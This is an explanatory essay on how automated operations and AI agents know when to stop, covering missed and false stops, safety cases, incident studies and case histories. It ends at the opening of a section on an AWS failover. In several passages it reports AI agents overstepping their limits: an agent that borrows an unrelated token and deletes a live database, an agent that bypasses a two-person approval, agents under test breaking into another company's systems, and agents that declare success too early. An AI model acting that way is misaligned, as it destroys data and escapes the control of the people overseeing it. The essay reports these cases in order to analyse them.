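# Knowing when to stop in automated operations: lessons from failures and trust in automation, and the place of stopping in a safety case

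## What does it mean for automated operations to know when to stop?

In automated operations, software runs, repairs and changes live computer systems with little or no human action at each step. Some of this software is simple, such as a script that restarts a crashed program, but some now consists of AI agents, which work through a task in several steps by calling tools such as a log search or a restart command. An agent that can change a live system can repair it or damage it further, so it matters when the agent stops. "Knowing when to stop" describes how automation behaves and doesn't imply awareness. Automation that knows when to stop does so when continuing would be riskier than stopping, continues otherwise, and leaves the system in a tolerable condition when it ends.

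*Large Language Models for Agentic NetOps and AIOps* (Bilal, Crowcroft and colleagues, 2026) surveys AI agents in network and cloud operations. Its running example is a typical incident, meaning an outage or degradation of a live system that calls for a response. A service becomes too slow just after a routine software release. An agent has to look up what changed, query logs and measurements, propose a remedy, and put any change to the live system through checks. Suppose the service takes payments for an online shop, and the agent finds error messages about database connections. It raises the number of connections the service may open and restarts the service. Ten minutes later, payments are as slow as before.

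The agent could now continue the repair by restarting the service again, in case the new setting did not take effect, or by trying something else, such as moving part of the traffic to another data centre. Its other options are all stops, in the broad sense of any break in the automation's own course of action. It can decline a step, such as moving the traffic, because nothing in the logs suggests a fault in the data centre. It can pause and watch the measurements. It can escalate by passing a decision to a person with the evidence for it ("the first fix failed, should I undo the release?"). It can go further and hand over the work itself to the on-call engineer. It can also roll the service back to its earlier version or configuration, or shut down the service or its own run.

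Rollback is an awkward way to stop, since it ends the repair by making one more change to the live system. If the release also changed the database layout, the old version may be unable to read the database. Bilal and colleagues class such database changes as high-risk actions because their side effects can last.

### Missed stops and false stops

A missed stop is when the automation carries on but should have stopped. In the payment example, the agent restarts the service a third and a fourth time, and each restart cuts off customers in the middle of paying. A false stop is the opposite error, where the automation stops but should have carried on. In the same example, the agent's next step would have fixed the problem, but it stops and wakes an engineer at three in the morning, and the shop loses half an hour of sales while she reads the logs.

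Reducing one error tends to increase the other. Suppose the agent estimates the probability $p$ that its next step will do harm, and stops when $p$ passes some threshold. The estimates are noisy, so harmless steps sometimes look worse than harmful ones. A lower threshold blocks more harmful steps, but also more harmless ones. Better evidence can reduce both errors at once, which moving the threshold can't do.

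The stopping threshold should depend on the losses from missed and false stops. If $p$ is the probability that a stop is needed, $M$ is the loss from a missed stop and $F$ is the loss from a false one, stopping has the lower expected loss when $pM > (1-p)F$, or $p > F/(F+M)$. If a missed stop is nine times as bad as a false one, the agent should stop whenever $p$ exceeds 0.1. Nine in ten of the stops made right at that threshold will be false, so a well-set agent can look overcautious to the people who work with it.

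*Guidance on the Safety Assurance of Autonomous Systems in Complex Environments (SACE)* (Hawkins, Alexander and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a drone that can fly safely in winds below 15 km/h. Sensors lag and drift, so its designers set its limit at 12 km/h. The margin protects against missed stops but causes a false stop whenever the wind blows steadily at 13 km/h.

An automated system can cause harm by stopping unnecessarily as well as by failing to stop when it should. Hawkins and colleagues describe an autonomous ship that can steer itself where the channel is wide enough. If it keeps control as the channel narrows, it may exceed its abilities, but if it gives up control in a wide channel, the crew may be unable to take over. People can make both errors with an escalator's red stop button, as Perez (2026) points out in *The Law of Stop*. In February 2026 a man fell at the bottom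 of an escalator at a station near Boston, and riders passed him for more than twenty minutes without pressing the button. He died ten days later. However, pressing the button without cause can also injure riders.

Because the errors trade off, an agent's overall stopping rate is nearly useless on its own. Bilal and colleagues illustrate this with an imaginary test in which an automatic rollback fires on 18 of 20 faulty releases and 2 of 20 healthy ones. It fires on 20 of the 40 releases, and that 50 percent rate could come from a very good mechanism or from one that fires at random. The informative figures are the 10 percent of faulty releases it missed and the 10 percent of healthy ones it undid.

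For diagnosis they propose a summary that they call StopScore:

$$\text{StopScore} = \Pr(\text{stop} \mid \text{insufficient evidence}) - \Pr(\text{stop} \mid \text{sufficient evidence})$$

Bilal and colleagues score an agent by subtracting its rate of false stops from its rate of necessary stops, so an agent that always stops scores zero, as does one that never stops. In their made-up example, the agent stops in 42 of 50 cases where the evidence is too thin and in 6 of 50 where it is good enough, which gives 0.84 − 0.12 = 0.72. An agent that made no false stops but missed 28 percent of the necessary ones would also score 0.72, as would one that made every necessary stop but stopped in 28 percent of the cases where the evidence was good enough. Those agents would behave very differently in a payment system, so Bilal and colleagues want both rates published next to the score.

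### Noticing, acting, and leaving the system safe

To stop well, an agent must notice that it has reached a limit, act on that, and put the system in a safe state, meaning a condition people can leave it in without unacceptable risk. An agent can have one of these abilities without the others.

Hawkins and colleagues build this separation into their guidance. They ask developers to define an operational domain model, which describes the conditions in which the system may act on its own. For the payment agent, it might cover one service, faults that follow a recent release, and permission to restart and roll back. Developers then have to show that the system recognises the edge of this domain, leaves the domain safely, and has a "minimum risk strategy" for when it is outside.

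Noticing a limit, acting on it and reaching a safe state can each fail separately. A system may not notice a limit that is poorly defined, as when a farm robot that may work in rain but not in snow encounters sleet. It may notice the limit but fail to act because no operator is available or the transfer of control breaks down. Hawkins and colleagues accept that continuing may then be the safest remaining option. Stopping can also leave a system in an unsafe state. Bilal and colleagues note that a network change with a correct end result can pass through unsafe stages in which traffic circles endlessly or is lost. An agent that recognised its mistake partway through such a change and halted immediately could leave the network in one of those stages.

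Stopping is therefore safe only if somebody has prepared a state for the system to stop in. Satellites have a "safe mode", in which they turn their solar panels to the sun, point their antennas at the ground and listen for commands. The payment service has no obvious equivalent, so its designers would have to choose one, perhaps the old version running with no changes pending.

Researchers have begun to measure the three abilities separately in agents that write and repair code. *Knowing When to Stop* (2026) studies how such agents behave when something blocks their task. It marks the step, $t^*$, at which an agent has collected enough evidence to recognise the obstacle, and counts the tool calls the agent makes after it. Other measures record whether the agent ended the run itself or reached a limit such as the 80-step cap, whether its final action was appropriate, and whether its report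 named the obstacle and cited the evidence. An agent could find the obstacle quickly and still score badly if it kept trying to get past it for another sixty steps or stopped without an explanation.

### Stops that the agent chooses and stops imposed on it

Something outside an agent can also stop it. A gate is a check that an action must pass before it runs. If the agent asks to delete a table and the gate blocks the request, the deletion doesn't happen, whatever the agent's reasoning was. A budget is a fixed limit on an agent's steps, time, cost or risk. A person can also stop the agent.

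A stop rule is a condition fixed in advance that ends or suspends automated action when it is met. It can rely on the agent to follow it or be enforced from outside the agent. For example, if the rule "after two failed fixes, escalate" is only written into the agent's instructions, it works only as well as the agent follows it. If a separate program counts the failed fixes and withdraws the agent's access after the second, stopping no longer depends on the agent's judgement. Bilal and colleagues want stop rules that software can enforce mechanically.

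An imposed stop works even when the agent's reasoning is faulty, because it doesn't depend on that reasoning. However, imposed stops often take effect regardless of the state of the work. For example, a budget of twenty tool calls can run out halfway through a configuration change. An imposed stop guarantees that the agent stops, but whoever designed the system around the agent has to ensure that stopping leaves the system in a safe state.

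The same difficulty arises in law. The EU AI Act requires that people be able to interrupt high-risk AI systems through a stop button or similar procedure that brings the system to "a halt in a safe state". Perez objects that the rules rarely specify what counts as a safe state or who may press the button. Stopping an agent is more complicated than stopping an escalator because several parties control the machinery, and a stop at one point may leave the activity running elsewhere. In the payment example, closing the agent's session does not cancel a restart it has already queued in another system. Perez recounts a real case from July 2026, when OpenAI agents under test broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Hugging Face detected and stopped the intrusion without knowing where it came from. OpenAI traced it to its own agents four days later.

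### What a safety case is

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use in a stated setting. Its basic parts are a claim, an argument, evidence and a context. For the payment agent, the claim might be that when one of its repairs fails, it stops before it causes more payments to be lost. The context would name the service, the kinds of fault, the agent's permissions and the engineer on call. The argument could be that an agent satisfies the claim if it has the three abilities to notice failure, act on it and reach a safe state. The evidence for these steps would be replays of past incidents, timed trials of the rollback and records of how fast engineers answer.

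The context is easy to overlook. If another team gives the agent permission to edit the database, the old safety case no longer covers it, even though the agent itself has not changed.

Safety cases come from industries where a single accident can kill many people. *Regulatory reform*, by the consultancy Risktec, traces the idea to the British nuclear industry and the Nuclear Installations Act of 1965, and its wider adoption to the industrial accidents at Flixborough and Seveso in the 1970s. The inquiry into the Piper Alpha disaster, which killed 167 people in July 1988, made 106 recommendations. The first, according to Thompson and Taylor's *Are Safety Cases past their sell by date?* (2018), was that regulation should require operators to submit a safety case for each installation. The British nuclear regulator, ONR, still gives its inspectors guidance on judging safety cases, including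 what to expect of their claims, arguments and evidence.

### How stopping can be a safety property when nothing has broken

In much of safety engineering, stopping at the wrong time is a safety problem, not only a quality or efficiency problem. In the *STPA Handbook*, a guide to a method of hazard analysis, Nancy Leveson starts from the premise that accidents can also come from unsafe interactions between components, even when none of them has failed. On this view, safety consists of constraints on how the parts behave together. Lecture notes from MIT OpenCourseWare list four ways in which a control action can be unsafe. The controller may fail to give a command that safety requires, give an unsafe command, give a safe one too early or too late, or end the action too soon or continue it too long. The last of these is close to a definition of the false stop (ending too soon) and the missed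 stop (continuing too long).

The 1993 crash of a Lufthansa Airbus A320 at Warsaw, a standard example, shows that a badly set condition can cause harm even when every part works as designed. Thomas (2018) explains in teaching slides that the aircraft's software treated the plane as landed only once the wheels bore 6.3 tons. On the wet runway the wheels skimmed over the water, so the software delayed the wheel brakes by four seconds and reverse thrust by nine, and two people died. Airbus later lowered the threshold to 2 tons. Because the delay was in braking an aircraft, the accident is not direct evidence about agents that fail to stop.

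The payment example can go wrong in the same way. Suppose the new release is slow because it requests far too much data from the database. The agent's working diagnosis is a shortage of connections, so it keeps adding them, and each addition puts more load on a database that other services share. The restart command works, the database responds as fast as it can, and no component has failed. The outage spreads because the agent continued a control action for too long, based on a mistaken understanding of the system.

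### Where the claim about operations comes from

Writing about AI in operations, Bilal and colleagues list common stop rules and then say that "knowing when to stop is part of the safety case". They cite three works in support. *Failures and Fixes* (Sillito and Kutomi, 2020) and *Learning from Lessons Learned* (Sillito and Pope, 2024) study software incidents. *Trust in Collaborative Automation in High Stakes Software Engineering Work* (Widder and colleagues, 2021) is a case study at NASA. Trust matters here because it affects how closely people watch an agent and when they step in. Ideally, that trust is calibrated, meaning it matches what the automation can do in the situation at hand.

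In this sentence, Bilal and colleagues assert a conclusion without explaining how it follows from the three studies, none of which set out to measure stopping. Elsewhere in the survey they apply a stricter standard, under which evidence from another domain can suggest a design requirement but cannot demonstrate that an operational agent meets it. Direct evidence is also scarce. Of the 185 sources in their evidence base, 28 evaluate language-model systems or components on operations tasks, and only 13 of those evaluate working operational systems. None of the 13 tests the complete chain from proposal through independent checking and execution to rollback.

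They do not write a safety case themselves either. They propose an "assurance contract", which ties each level of an agent's authority to permitted tools, required evidence, gates, budgets and duties to roll back and keep records. They explicitly distinguish this from a safety case, which argues why the system is acceptably safe. For stopping, that argument still has to be built from the evidence, and it would have to show that carrying on does real harm in live systems, that people can use a stop when it comes, and that engineers can specify and test one before they depend on it.

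## What do studies of software incidents show about interventions that make things worse?

Engineers sometimes make an outage worse while trying to end it. Sillito and Kutomi (2020) describe several such cases in *Failures and Fixes*, a study of thirty incidents that examines how software systems fail and how engineers restore them. Fifteen incidents came from interviews of about an hour with eight engineers, who had between two and twenty years of experience in incident response. The other fifteen came from reports that companies had published after an outage. To find fifteen reports with enough detail, Sillito and Kutomi went through 584, taken in random order from ten online lists. Most of the reports covered the cause and the fix, often to reassure customers, but left out how engineers had found the fault.

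In 11 of the 30 incidents, the system had outgrown some limit, such as disk space or the load a database could take. Releases of new code or settings set off another 10, failures of hardware or underlying software caused 6, and infrastructure changes caused 3. So at least 13 incidents began with a change to a working system. *Understanding Software Failures Through Incident Report Analysis*, which used a language model to classify 348 reports from the public Verica Open Incident Database (VOID), found a higher share, with over half of incidents stemming from software changes. A repair is also a change to a live system, and engineers usually make it in a hurry.

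### Repairs that did harm

Sillito and Kutomi observed that engineers take fewer precautions than usual with changes they make during an incident, and that these changes can add to the damage. Engineers did little testing before most of the repairs in the study because the problems were urgent. In one exception, the service was only partly down, so the team tested its repair away from the live system and waited for a quiet hour to apply it.

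One of the harmful repairs began when heavy load on a database interrupted replication, the process that keeps a second copy of the data up to date. An engineer trying to speed up the copying accidentally deleted about 300 GB. The team looked for a recent backup and found none. The backup tool had been failing for some time because its version did not match the database's, and a wrong setting in the email system had kept the warnings from reaching anyone. The team never recovered some of the data.

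In another incident, a faulty setting and several database failures together caused an outage. Engineers rolled the setting back, which produced a combination of settings that nobody had tested. The settings were incompatible, so the rollback caused a further failure.

In one incident, automation turned a partial outage into a complete one. A busy service had slowed down and some requests were failing. The service ran on many machines behind a load balancer, which distributes requests among them and regularly sends each one a test request, called a health check. If a machine fails the check, the load balancer takes it out of service. The machines were healthy, but the partial outage caused them to fail their health checks, so the load balancer removed all of them.

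Of these cases, only the health-check incident is plainly a failure to stop. Removing a machine that fails its test makes sense when one machine is broken, but the load balancer kept removing machines until none were left. The deletion was a slip in the middle of a reasonable repair. A check on the command might have prevented it, but there was no obvious point when the engineer should have abandoned the repair. The rollback was itself a stop, and it did harm because the state it restored was unsafe.

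Sillito and Kutomi think hurried repairs are often appropriate, since a step that might cause an outage is less of a worry when there is one already. During an outage, failing to stop when necessary does less harm because there is less left to lose, and stopping unnecessarily does more harm because customers go on waiting. Both effects favour carrying on. However, this argument applies only to what the outage has already taken away. The engineer who deleted 300 GB lost data that the outage had not destroyed, and the load balancer shut off the part of the service that was still working.

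Engineers in another of the thirty incidents seem to have reasoned this way. After a brief network interruption, the software that manages a group of databases rearranged them in a way that the applications could not use, and some new data did not reach every copy. The engineers switched off features of the service to "prioritize data integrity over site usability and time to recover". The service stayed degraded for just over 24 hours, and they reconciled more than 900 database entries by hand. The alternative to stopping might have been a shorter outage with more lost data, but we can't tell from the report.

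### Stops that engineers regretted

Removing the cause of an incident does not always end it. Sillito and Kutomi found that failures spread from one part of a system to others, and that repairing the first part does not automatically repair the others. One team corrected a fault that had been corrupting web pages, but then had to delete the corrupted copies that other machines had stored. After another team fixed a partial outage, unnoticed problems in other services set off a second wave of failures. The team tried restarting parts of the system, but this failed, so they had to restart all of it, which temporarily disconnected millions of users.

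An agent that ends its run as soon as it has removed the cause may leave the rest of the system broken, while one that judges by symptoms may mistake a correct repair for a failed one. An engineer in the study made the second mistake. He rightly suspected that a new release was writing bad data to a cache, a store of ready-made answers, and he began to roll the release back. The bad data stayed in the cache, so the old version seemed to be faulty too. He was not confident enough to ignore the errors, so he abandoned the correct rollback, which was a false stop. His team later deployed a fix for the fault, and the whole repair took hours.

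Sillito and Pope (2024), in *Learning From Lessons Learned*, report a similar regret. Their preliminary findings on what organisations learn from failure draw on seven interviews and 13 published incident reports, from which they extracted 50 lessons. In one incident, the trouble started at the same time as a settings change. Several engineers reviewed the change, dismissed it as irrelevant and decided not to roll it back. Their conclusion afterwards, which they called "less a lesson learned than a maxim ignored", was that rolling back is usually the right decision.

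Sillito and Kutomi describe what is probably the same incident. In their account, the engineers could not see how the change could have caused a memory leak, and investigated for several more hours before they understood the connection. Two other reports in the 2024 sample also closely match incidents from 2020, including a database downgrade that failed at the daily peak in traffic. The two studies therefore seem to share some material, so counting the regretted decision twice would overstate the evidence.

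This error is also hard to classify. An engineer or agent who declines a rollback when it is the next step in the repair makes a false stop. But running with the faulty settings was also a course of action, and leaving them in place was a failure to stop it. Incident reports don't specify which course of action to judge, so two careful readers could code the same event in opposite ways.

The team's lesson, "When a change coincides with the trouble, roll it back," would have saved these engineers hours, but rolling back is not always safe. The engineers who undid a change and ended up with an untested combination of settings caused a further failure.

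### Late alarms and neglected tools

To stop at the right moment, automation needs timely evidence that something is going wrong. Sillito and Kutomi classed detection as late in 17 of the thirty incidents. In the interview sample, people were late every time. Automatic alarms did better, but were still late in 5 of 9 cases.

Many alarms use fixed thresholds, which Sillito and Kutomi call fragile and incomplete. Engineers have to keep adjusting these thresholds by hand. One team's alarm went off after three consecutive readings in which the slowest 0.1 percent of requests took more than 200 milliseconds. The cause was a new release that wrote too many log entries and was filling up the disks. An alarm on disk space would have caught the problem sooner and pointed to its cause. These alarms called engineers to incidents, and nobody in the study tested them as stop rules. But a rule such as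 "stop if response times rise after a repair" would depend on the same measurements, and there is no reason to expect it to be more reliable.

The tools engineers use to respond to incidents can also fail. Sillito and Kutomi observed that organisations test and monitor these tools less carefully than the main systems. In one incident, a wrong setting in the alerting tool delayed the first notification by four hours, and the team then found that a repair procedure it wanted to use worked well only while the service was online. The missing backups in the deletion incident are another example. An agent that stops safely has to rely on these same tools to warn someone or restore an earlier state.

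One incident in Sillito and Pope's sample offers a related warning about the people an agent would escalate to. Automation failed, and engineers struggled to restore the service by hand. Their report lists the lesson that automating operational tasks erodes human knowledge and leads to reliance. This is one team's explanation of a single incident, and it includes no measure of what the engineers knew before.

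A team may also learn from an incident that its automation needs a limit but never add one. In the sample, 29 of the 50 lessons had at least one planned action. Plans are weak evidence of change, and *Characterizing Post-Incident Software Evolution* (2026) notes that earlier research concentrated more on the analysis and planning after an incident than on the changes engineers then made. One of Sillito and Pope's interviewees had seen changes based on lessons from one incident lead to new incidents. Organisations with more at stake do not necessarily do better. For *Learning From Software Failures*, Anandayuvaraj, Lund and colleagues (2025) interviewed ten engineers at a national space research centre and five at other organisations where failures can be catastrophic. They found that learning from failure was informal and inconsistent, and that failures recurred.

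### How often automation makes an incident worse

Sillito and Kutomi did not count harmful repairs, and most of the repairs they describe were made by people. Nash (2024) studied automation directly in *Exploring the Unintended Consequences of Automation in Software*, using reports from the VOID database. Nash searched more than 10,000 reports for terms such as "automation", "load balancer", "self-healing" and "alert", which left 459, and a first round of coding reduced these to 189. Nash coded whether automation had detected the incident, contributed to it, hindered the repair or been part of the solution, whether people had to intervene manually, and whether the follow-up tasks involved automation.

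Automation often had more than one of these roles in the same incident. The VOID's announcement of the research (2024) listed ways automation made matters worse. One was the retry storm, in which programs keep repeating failed requests and overload a service that is already struggling. Another was automation that hindered engineers' access to logs and other data, making it harder for them to understand what was happening.

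The best-known result is that people had to intervene in 75 percent of the incidents that involved automation. This figure leaves out most of the faults that automation repairs by itself, because they usually don't become incidents. Suppose a company's automation deals with 10,000 faults in a year, 100 of them grow into incidents that the company writes up, and engineers have to intervene in 75 of those. People then intervened in 75 percent of the reported incidents but in 0.75 percent of the faults. The actual number of faults that automation repairs by itself is unknown.

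The 75 percent figure also combines good behaviour with bad. It would count both a load balancer that causes an outage engineers have to undo and an automatic repair that detects that it cannot fix a problem, pauses and calls an engineer, as it should. The figure shows that automation in published incidents usually needed human help, but not how often it should have stopped sooner.

More recent and larger studies don't supply that number either. Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf*, collected 695 incidents with deployed AI agents from two public databases and sorted them into 12 kinds of failure. In one incident, an Amazon agent assigned to fix a bug bypassed a required two-person approval and took a cloud service offline for about thirteen hours. They come closer to studying stops than the earlier work does, because they separated incidents in which nobody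 intervened in time from those in which an intervention or a handover failed. They found that what a person could see, stop or undo depended heavily on how much the agent did between points of human involvement. All 12 kinds of failure occurred among both closely supervised and more independent agents, but the incidents with more independent agents included actions that nobody could reverse. Because the collection includes only cases with an actual failure or harm, it cannot show how often agents fail.

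Tests with staged faults can give a rate, because the researchers know how many repairs the agents attempted. In *SREGym* (2026), a set of 90 such faults, AI agents repaired between 40.4 and 78.5 percent of them, depending on the agent and the model. The remainder is not a rate of harm, because a failed repair may leave the system as it was. *Incident-Arena* (2026), a smaller set of 20 repair tasks, gives more detail on how agents failed. Common problems were repairs that did not last, declaring success too early and taking actions without permission. Declaring success too early is a false stop and taking a forbidden action is a failure to decline a step, so AI agents make both errors, at least in tests.

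### What incident reports leave out

All the studies of real incidents have a selection problem. Sillito and Kutomi noticed that their interviewees preferred to talk about notable incidents, some of them years old, and that companies publish reports mainly on significant ones. This mattered little for their purpose, because they did not try to generalise statistically, but it is a bigger problem for anyone who wants to know how often a repair does harm.

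Companies also differ in how much they publish. *CloudIR-Bench* (2026) collects 950 incident reports from five large cloud systems, including 429 (45 percent) from the software company Atlassian, 176 from Google Cloud and 120 from Microsoft's Azure. These counts surely reflect publishing habits more than reliability. Reports also vary in quality, and those in the VOID ranged from social media posts and status pages to thorough investigations when Nash (2022) described them.

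Even a thorough investigation may not record the harm done by a repair. *Enhancing reliability in AI inference services* (2025), a study of serious incidents in services that run AI models, has a category called "mitigation failure" for whatever delayed the repair. If an engineer restarted the wrong machines and doubled the size of the outage, the researchers would record the delay, but the extra damage could be missing from the data.

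To judge how well automation stops, one would need to know about four kinds of event, and the public record covers them very unevenly.

| | Automation stopped | Automation carried on |
|---|---|---|
| **Stopping was right** | Near miss, rarely written up | Missed stop, written up if the outage was large |
| **Carrying on was right** | False stop, likely to look like a slow repair | Routine success, nothing to write up |

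The rate of missed stops depends on both cells of the top row, and the rate of false stops on both cells of the bottom row. According to ITOps Times, fewer than 1 percent of the 1,803 incident reports in the first edition of the VOID's research dealt with a near miss. Incident reports can therefore show that missed stops happen and how they unfold, but we can't calculate either rate from them.

### From harmful repairs to a claim about safety

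Bilal and colleagues cite both of Sillito's studies for the claim that knowing when to stop is part of the safety case. To get from the studies to the claim, one has to accept something like the following:

1. Repairs can make an incident worse.
2. In some of these cases, an earlier stop would have prevented the harm.
3. The person or program making the repair could have recognised in time that it should stop.
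4. Stopping would have left the system in a tolerable condition.
5. What is true of engineers' repairs is also true of automated ones.

If all of this holds, how an automated repairer stops affects how much harm it does. A safety argument should then cover how it stops, at least where an outage or data loss counts as a safety matter, as it would for a system that handles emergency calls.

Sillito and Kutomi report a few clear cases of repairs doing harm, which is enough to establish that they can. The health-check incident shows that automated repairs can also go wrong and that an earlier stop can prevent harm, though it is a single incident with a very simple program. Automation may well need stops more than engineers do, since it can repeat a mistake across a whole system before anyone notices. This is a plausible inference from the evidence, but neither study shows it. Stopping would have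 left a tolerable condition in some cases but not in others, because a service that has already started to fail keeps failing while the agent waits.

The weakest assumption is that someone or something could have recognised the need to stop in time. People who write incident reports know the outcome, so a step that led to disaster looks to them like an obvious place to have paused, though it often didn't look that way at the time. The engineer who deleted the data did not know that the backups were failing. The engineers who declined to roll back had the relevant change in front of them, and several people looked at it. Nothing in these studies suggests that an agent would have read the same evidence better. A more cautious agent would also abandon more repairs that would have worked, and nobody can say whether the extra caution would be an improvement without knowing how often the agent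 would stop when it should continue and continue when it should stop.

This objection has less force against limits that don't depend on a diagnosis. A rule that the load balancer may never remove more than, say, a fifth of the machines would have kept most of them in service, whatever was causing them to fail their tests. Sillito and Kutomi suggest a similar limit for automated repair, in which a program responds to a memory leak by restarting machines 20 percent at a time. The incident studies therefore support fixed limits on the size of an intervention much more strongly than they support relying on an agent to notice that its repair is going wrong.

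## What happened when automation carried on too long, or stopped badly?

Official and first-hand accounts of single failures include details that studies of many incidents mostly leave out, such as the order of events, often to the minute or second, and the evidence available at the time. At the trading firm Knight Capital, on the Boeing 737 MAX and at the software company PocketOS, automation carried on when it should have stopped. At Facebook, Amazon Web Services and the robotaxi company Cruise, automation stopped in a way that did harm. Like the incident reports, these cases can't show how common such failures are, and only the PocketOS case involved an AI agent with access to live systems.

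### Knight Capital's order router

On 1 August 2012, an order router went wrong at Knight Capital, which handled about a tenth of all trading in US-listed shares. The US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the stock market regulator, investigated. Press figures for the losses differ, but the SEC's *Order Instituting Administrative and Cease-and-Desist Proceedings* (2013) gives exact times and sums. Knight settled without admitting or denying the findings.

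The router split each customer's order into smaller orders and sent them to exchanges. It had once used a function called Power Peg, which Knight abandoned in 2003 but left on its servers. Power Peg relied on a counter to stop sending small orders once the customer's order was complete. In 2005 Knight moved the counter to another part of the program and did not test Power Peg again. If anyone switched Power Peg back on, it would now send orders without end.

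Knight did this by accident. In late July 2012 it installed new code on the router's eight servers that reused the setting that had once activated Power Peg. A technician missed one server, and nobody checked the work. On 1 August, between 8:01 and the market's opening at 9:30, an internal system sent staff 97 emails with the error "Power Peg disabled". Knight had not designed these emails as alerts, and staff generally did not read them.

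When the market opened, the eighth server kept sending out small orders to fill customers' orders that were already complete. Another part of Knight's system had recorded that they were complete, but this information never reached the router. In about 45 minutes, 212 customer orders led to 4 million trades. Knight accidentally bought about $3.5 billion of shares and sold $3.15 billion of shares that it did not own. It lost more than $460 million on these positions.

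Senior staff saw when the market opened that positions were building up in an account with a $2 million limit. But the limit was not connected to anything that could block orders, and the monitoring screen did not display it. If the positions grew at a steady rate, they passed $2 million in less than a second, too fast for a person to enforce the limit, though a program could have.

Knight also had no procedure for halting the router, so its engineers searched for the fault while the router kept trading. In one attempted repair, they removed the new code from the seven servers that were working properly, which activated Power Peg on those servers too. As in some of the incidents that Sillito and Kutomi studied, the rollback restored a state worse than the one it replaced. Disconnecting the router without understanding the fault would have been better than this repair. The SEC concluded that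 technicians had needed clear guidance on when to disconnect a malfunctioning system from the market.

The SEC (2013) announced that Knight had agreed to pay $12 million and to hire an independent consultant. The consultant's review had to cover software releases, incident response and the automatic link between the firm's capital limits and its orders. Knight already had reason to look at its limits more broadly, because in October 2011 it had lost nearly $7.5 million when one of its trading desks used test data to quote prices in the live market. It changed that system but did not ask whether other systems could also send mistaken orders.

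### The Boeing 737 MAX

The Boeing 737 MAX had a flight-control function called MCAS, which pushed the aircraft's nose down when a single sensor indicated that the angle between the wing and the oncoming air was too steep. It did this by moving the horizontal stabiliser, the large surface on the tail. The pilots could counter MCAS with switches on the control column, but it could act again five seconds after they released them.

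On Lion Air flight 610, on 29 October 2018, the sensor's reading was about 20 degrees too high. MCAS pushed the nose down more than twenty times while the pilots kept countering it. The aircraft crashed about twelve minutes after take-off, killing all 189 people on board. The software did not use the reading from a second sensor on the other side of the nose, which was very different. It treated each of the pilots' corrections as a reset, though their repetition was also evidence that something was wrong.

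Pilots of the Boeing 737 MAX could stop MCAS, the automated system that pushed the nose down, with two switches that cut power to the stabiliser's motor. A Lion Air crew used them and landed safely the day before the same aircraft crashed with the same fault in October 2018. The crew of Ethiopian Airlines flight 302 also used them, on 10 March 2019, but MCAS had already moved the stabiliser, and the aircraft was flying too fast for the crew to turn it back by hand. They apparently restored the power to get help from the motor, and MCAS pushed the nose down again. All 157 people on board died.

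The US aviation regulator grounded the aircraft that month through an emergency order, which Perez cites as an example of a public power to stop. Boeing changed the software so that it compares both sensors and stays off if they disagree substantially. It can also act only once each time the angle becomes too steep, and can never move the stabiliser further than pilots can counter with the control column. The last limit addresses the problem on the Ethiopian flight, where the crew switched the automation off but could not reverse the stabiliser movement it had caused.

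### The PocketOS database

PocketOS makes booking and payment software for car rental companies. According to the AI Incident Database's *Railway API* page, a coding agent deleted the company's live database on 24 April 2026. The founder, Crane, gave the fullest account in a post the next day, *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*. The agent was Cursor, running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6.

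Crane writes that the agent was working on a routine task in a test environment when it found that some login details did not match. It decided to fix this by deleting a storage volume at Railway, the company's cloud provider. It searched for an access token and found one in an unrelated file. The token was created for managing web addresses, but it also gave permission to delete volumes. The agent then deleted the volume, which held the live database, with a single request that took nine seconds.

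The mismatch was a good reason to pause and ask someone, and so was having to borrow a token from an unrelated file. When Crane asked for an explanation, the agent wrote that it had guessed the deletion would affect only the test environment, and that it had broken a rule against destructive commands. Crane calls this a confession, but a language model's later explanation of an action is weak evidence of what produced it. The rule as quoted refers to commands in Git, a tool for tracking versions of code, so it did not clearly cover databases.

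Railway disputes Crane's claims that every Railway token has full powers and that the backups disappeared with the volume. In *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, Abdelwahab replies for Railway that narrower tokens existed, although the company had not made the choice obvious, and that the backups only appeared to be gone. It is also disputed how far PocketOS was at fault. TechSpot's *AI coding agent running Claude wiped a startup's database* describes the agent as having access to live infrastructure, not working strictly in a test environment, and IBTimes UK's *Startup Says AI Agent Went Rogue, Deleted Database, and Broke Live Systems* reports that commentators would not rule out user error.

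The damage was smaller than Crane first feared. On the Saturday after the deletion, rental companies had no booking records for the customers at their counters. PocketOS restored a three-month-old copy and rebuilt what it could from payment records and emails. Railway then recovered the data, apparently in full, and told Crane on 27 April (Tom's Hardware, *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database*, 2026).

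A rule such as "escalate after two failed fixes" would not have helped, because the agent did the damage in one attempt. A person could not have intervened within nine seconds, so either the agent had to decline the step or a gate had to block it. At the time, people who deleted a volume through Railway's website had 48 hours to undo it, but deletions requested by programs took effect at once. Railway has since extended the 48 hours to those requests and also delayed the deletion of backups. The agent could still make the same mistake, but someone would now have time to reverse it.

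### Facebook's name servers

On 4 October 2021, Facebook and its sister apps went offline. *The Router Change That Deleted Facebook* (2026) reports, citing Reuters, that the outage lasted nearly six hours and affected 3.5 billion users. The network-monitoring firm ThousandEyes, in its *Facebook outage analysis*, says it lasted more than seven hours.

According to Facebook (2021), engineers doing routine maintenance issued a command to assess the available capacity of the backbone, the network that connects the company's data centres. The command disconnected the whole backbone instead. Facebook had a tool to audit such commands, but a bug prevented it from stopping this one.

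A second mechanism then stopped when it would have been better to carry on. Facebook's name servers give other computers the internet addresses of its services. They sit at many smaller sites around the world, and each site announces a route for other networks to reach its servers. Facebook had designed the sites to withdraw these announcements if they lost contact with the data centres. This makes sense when one site has a bad connection, since users can turn to another. On 4 October every site lost contact, so they all withdrew their announcements at once. The name servers were still working, but nobody could reach them, according to Communications of the ACM.

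Each site detected its own problem correctly, but the right response depended on whether other sites were also cut off, which it had no way to check.

The harm added by the withdrawal is hard to estimate because the apps depend on the data centres, so most would have failed even if the name servers had stayed reachable. ThousandEyes argues that the outage went beyond the name servers, and that something also kept a very capable operations team from fixing it quickly. Facebook declined to give the Communications of the ACM more detail about the audit tool, so outsiders cannot judge whether the repaired version would catch a similar command.

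### Amazon's failover

Amazon Web Services (AWS), which rents computing power to other companies, had a similar problem on 20 October 2025, near the end of a long chain of failures. AWS's *Summary of the Amazon DynamoDB Service Disruption* describes the chain. All times are Pacific.

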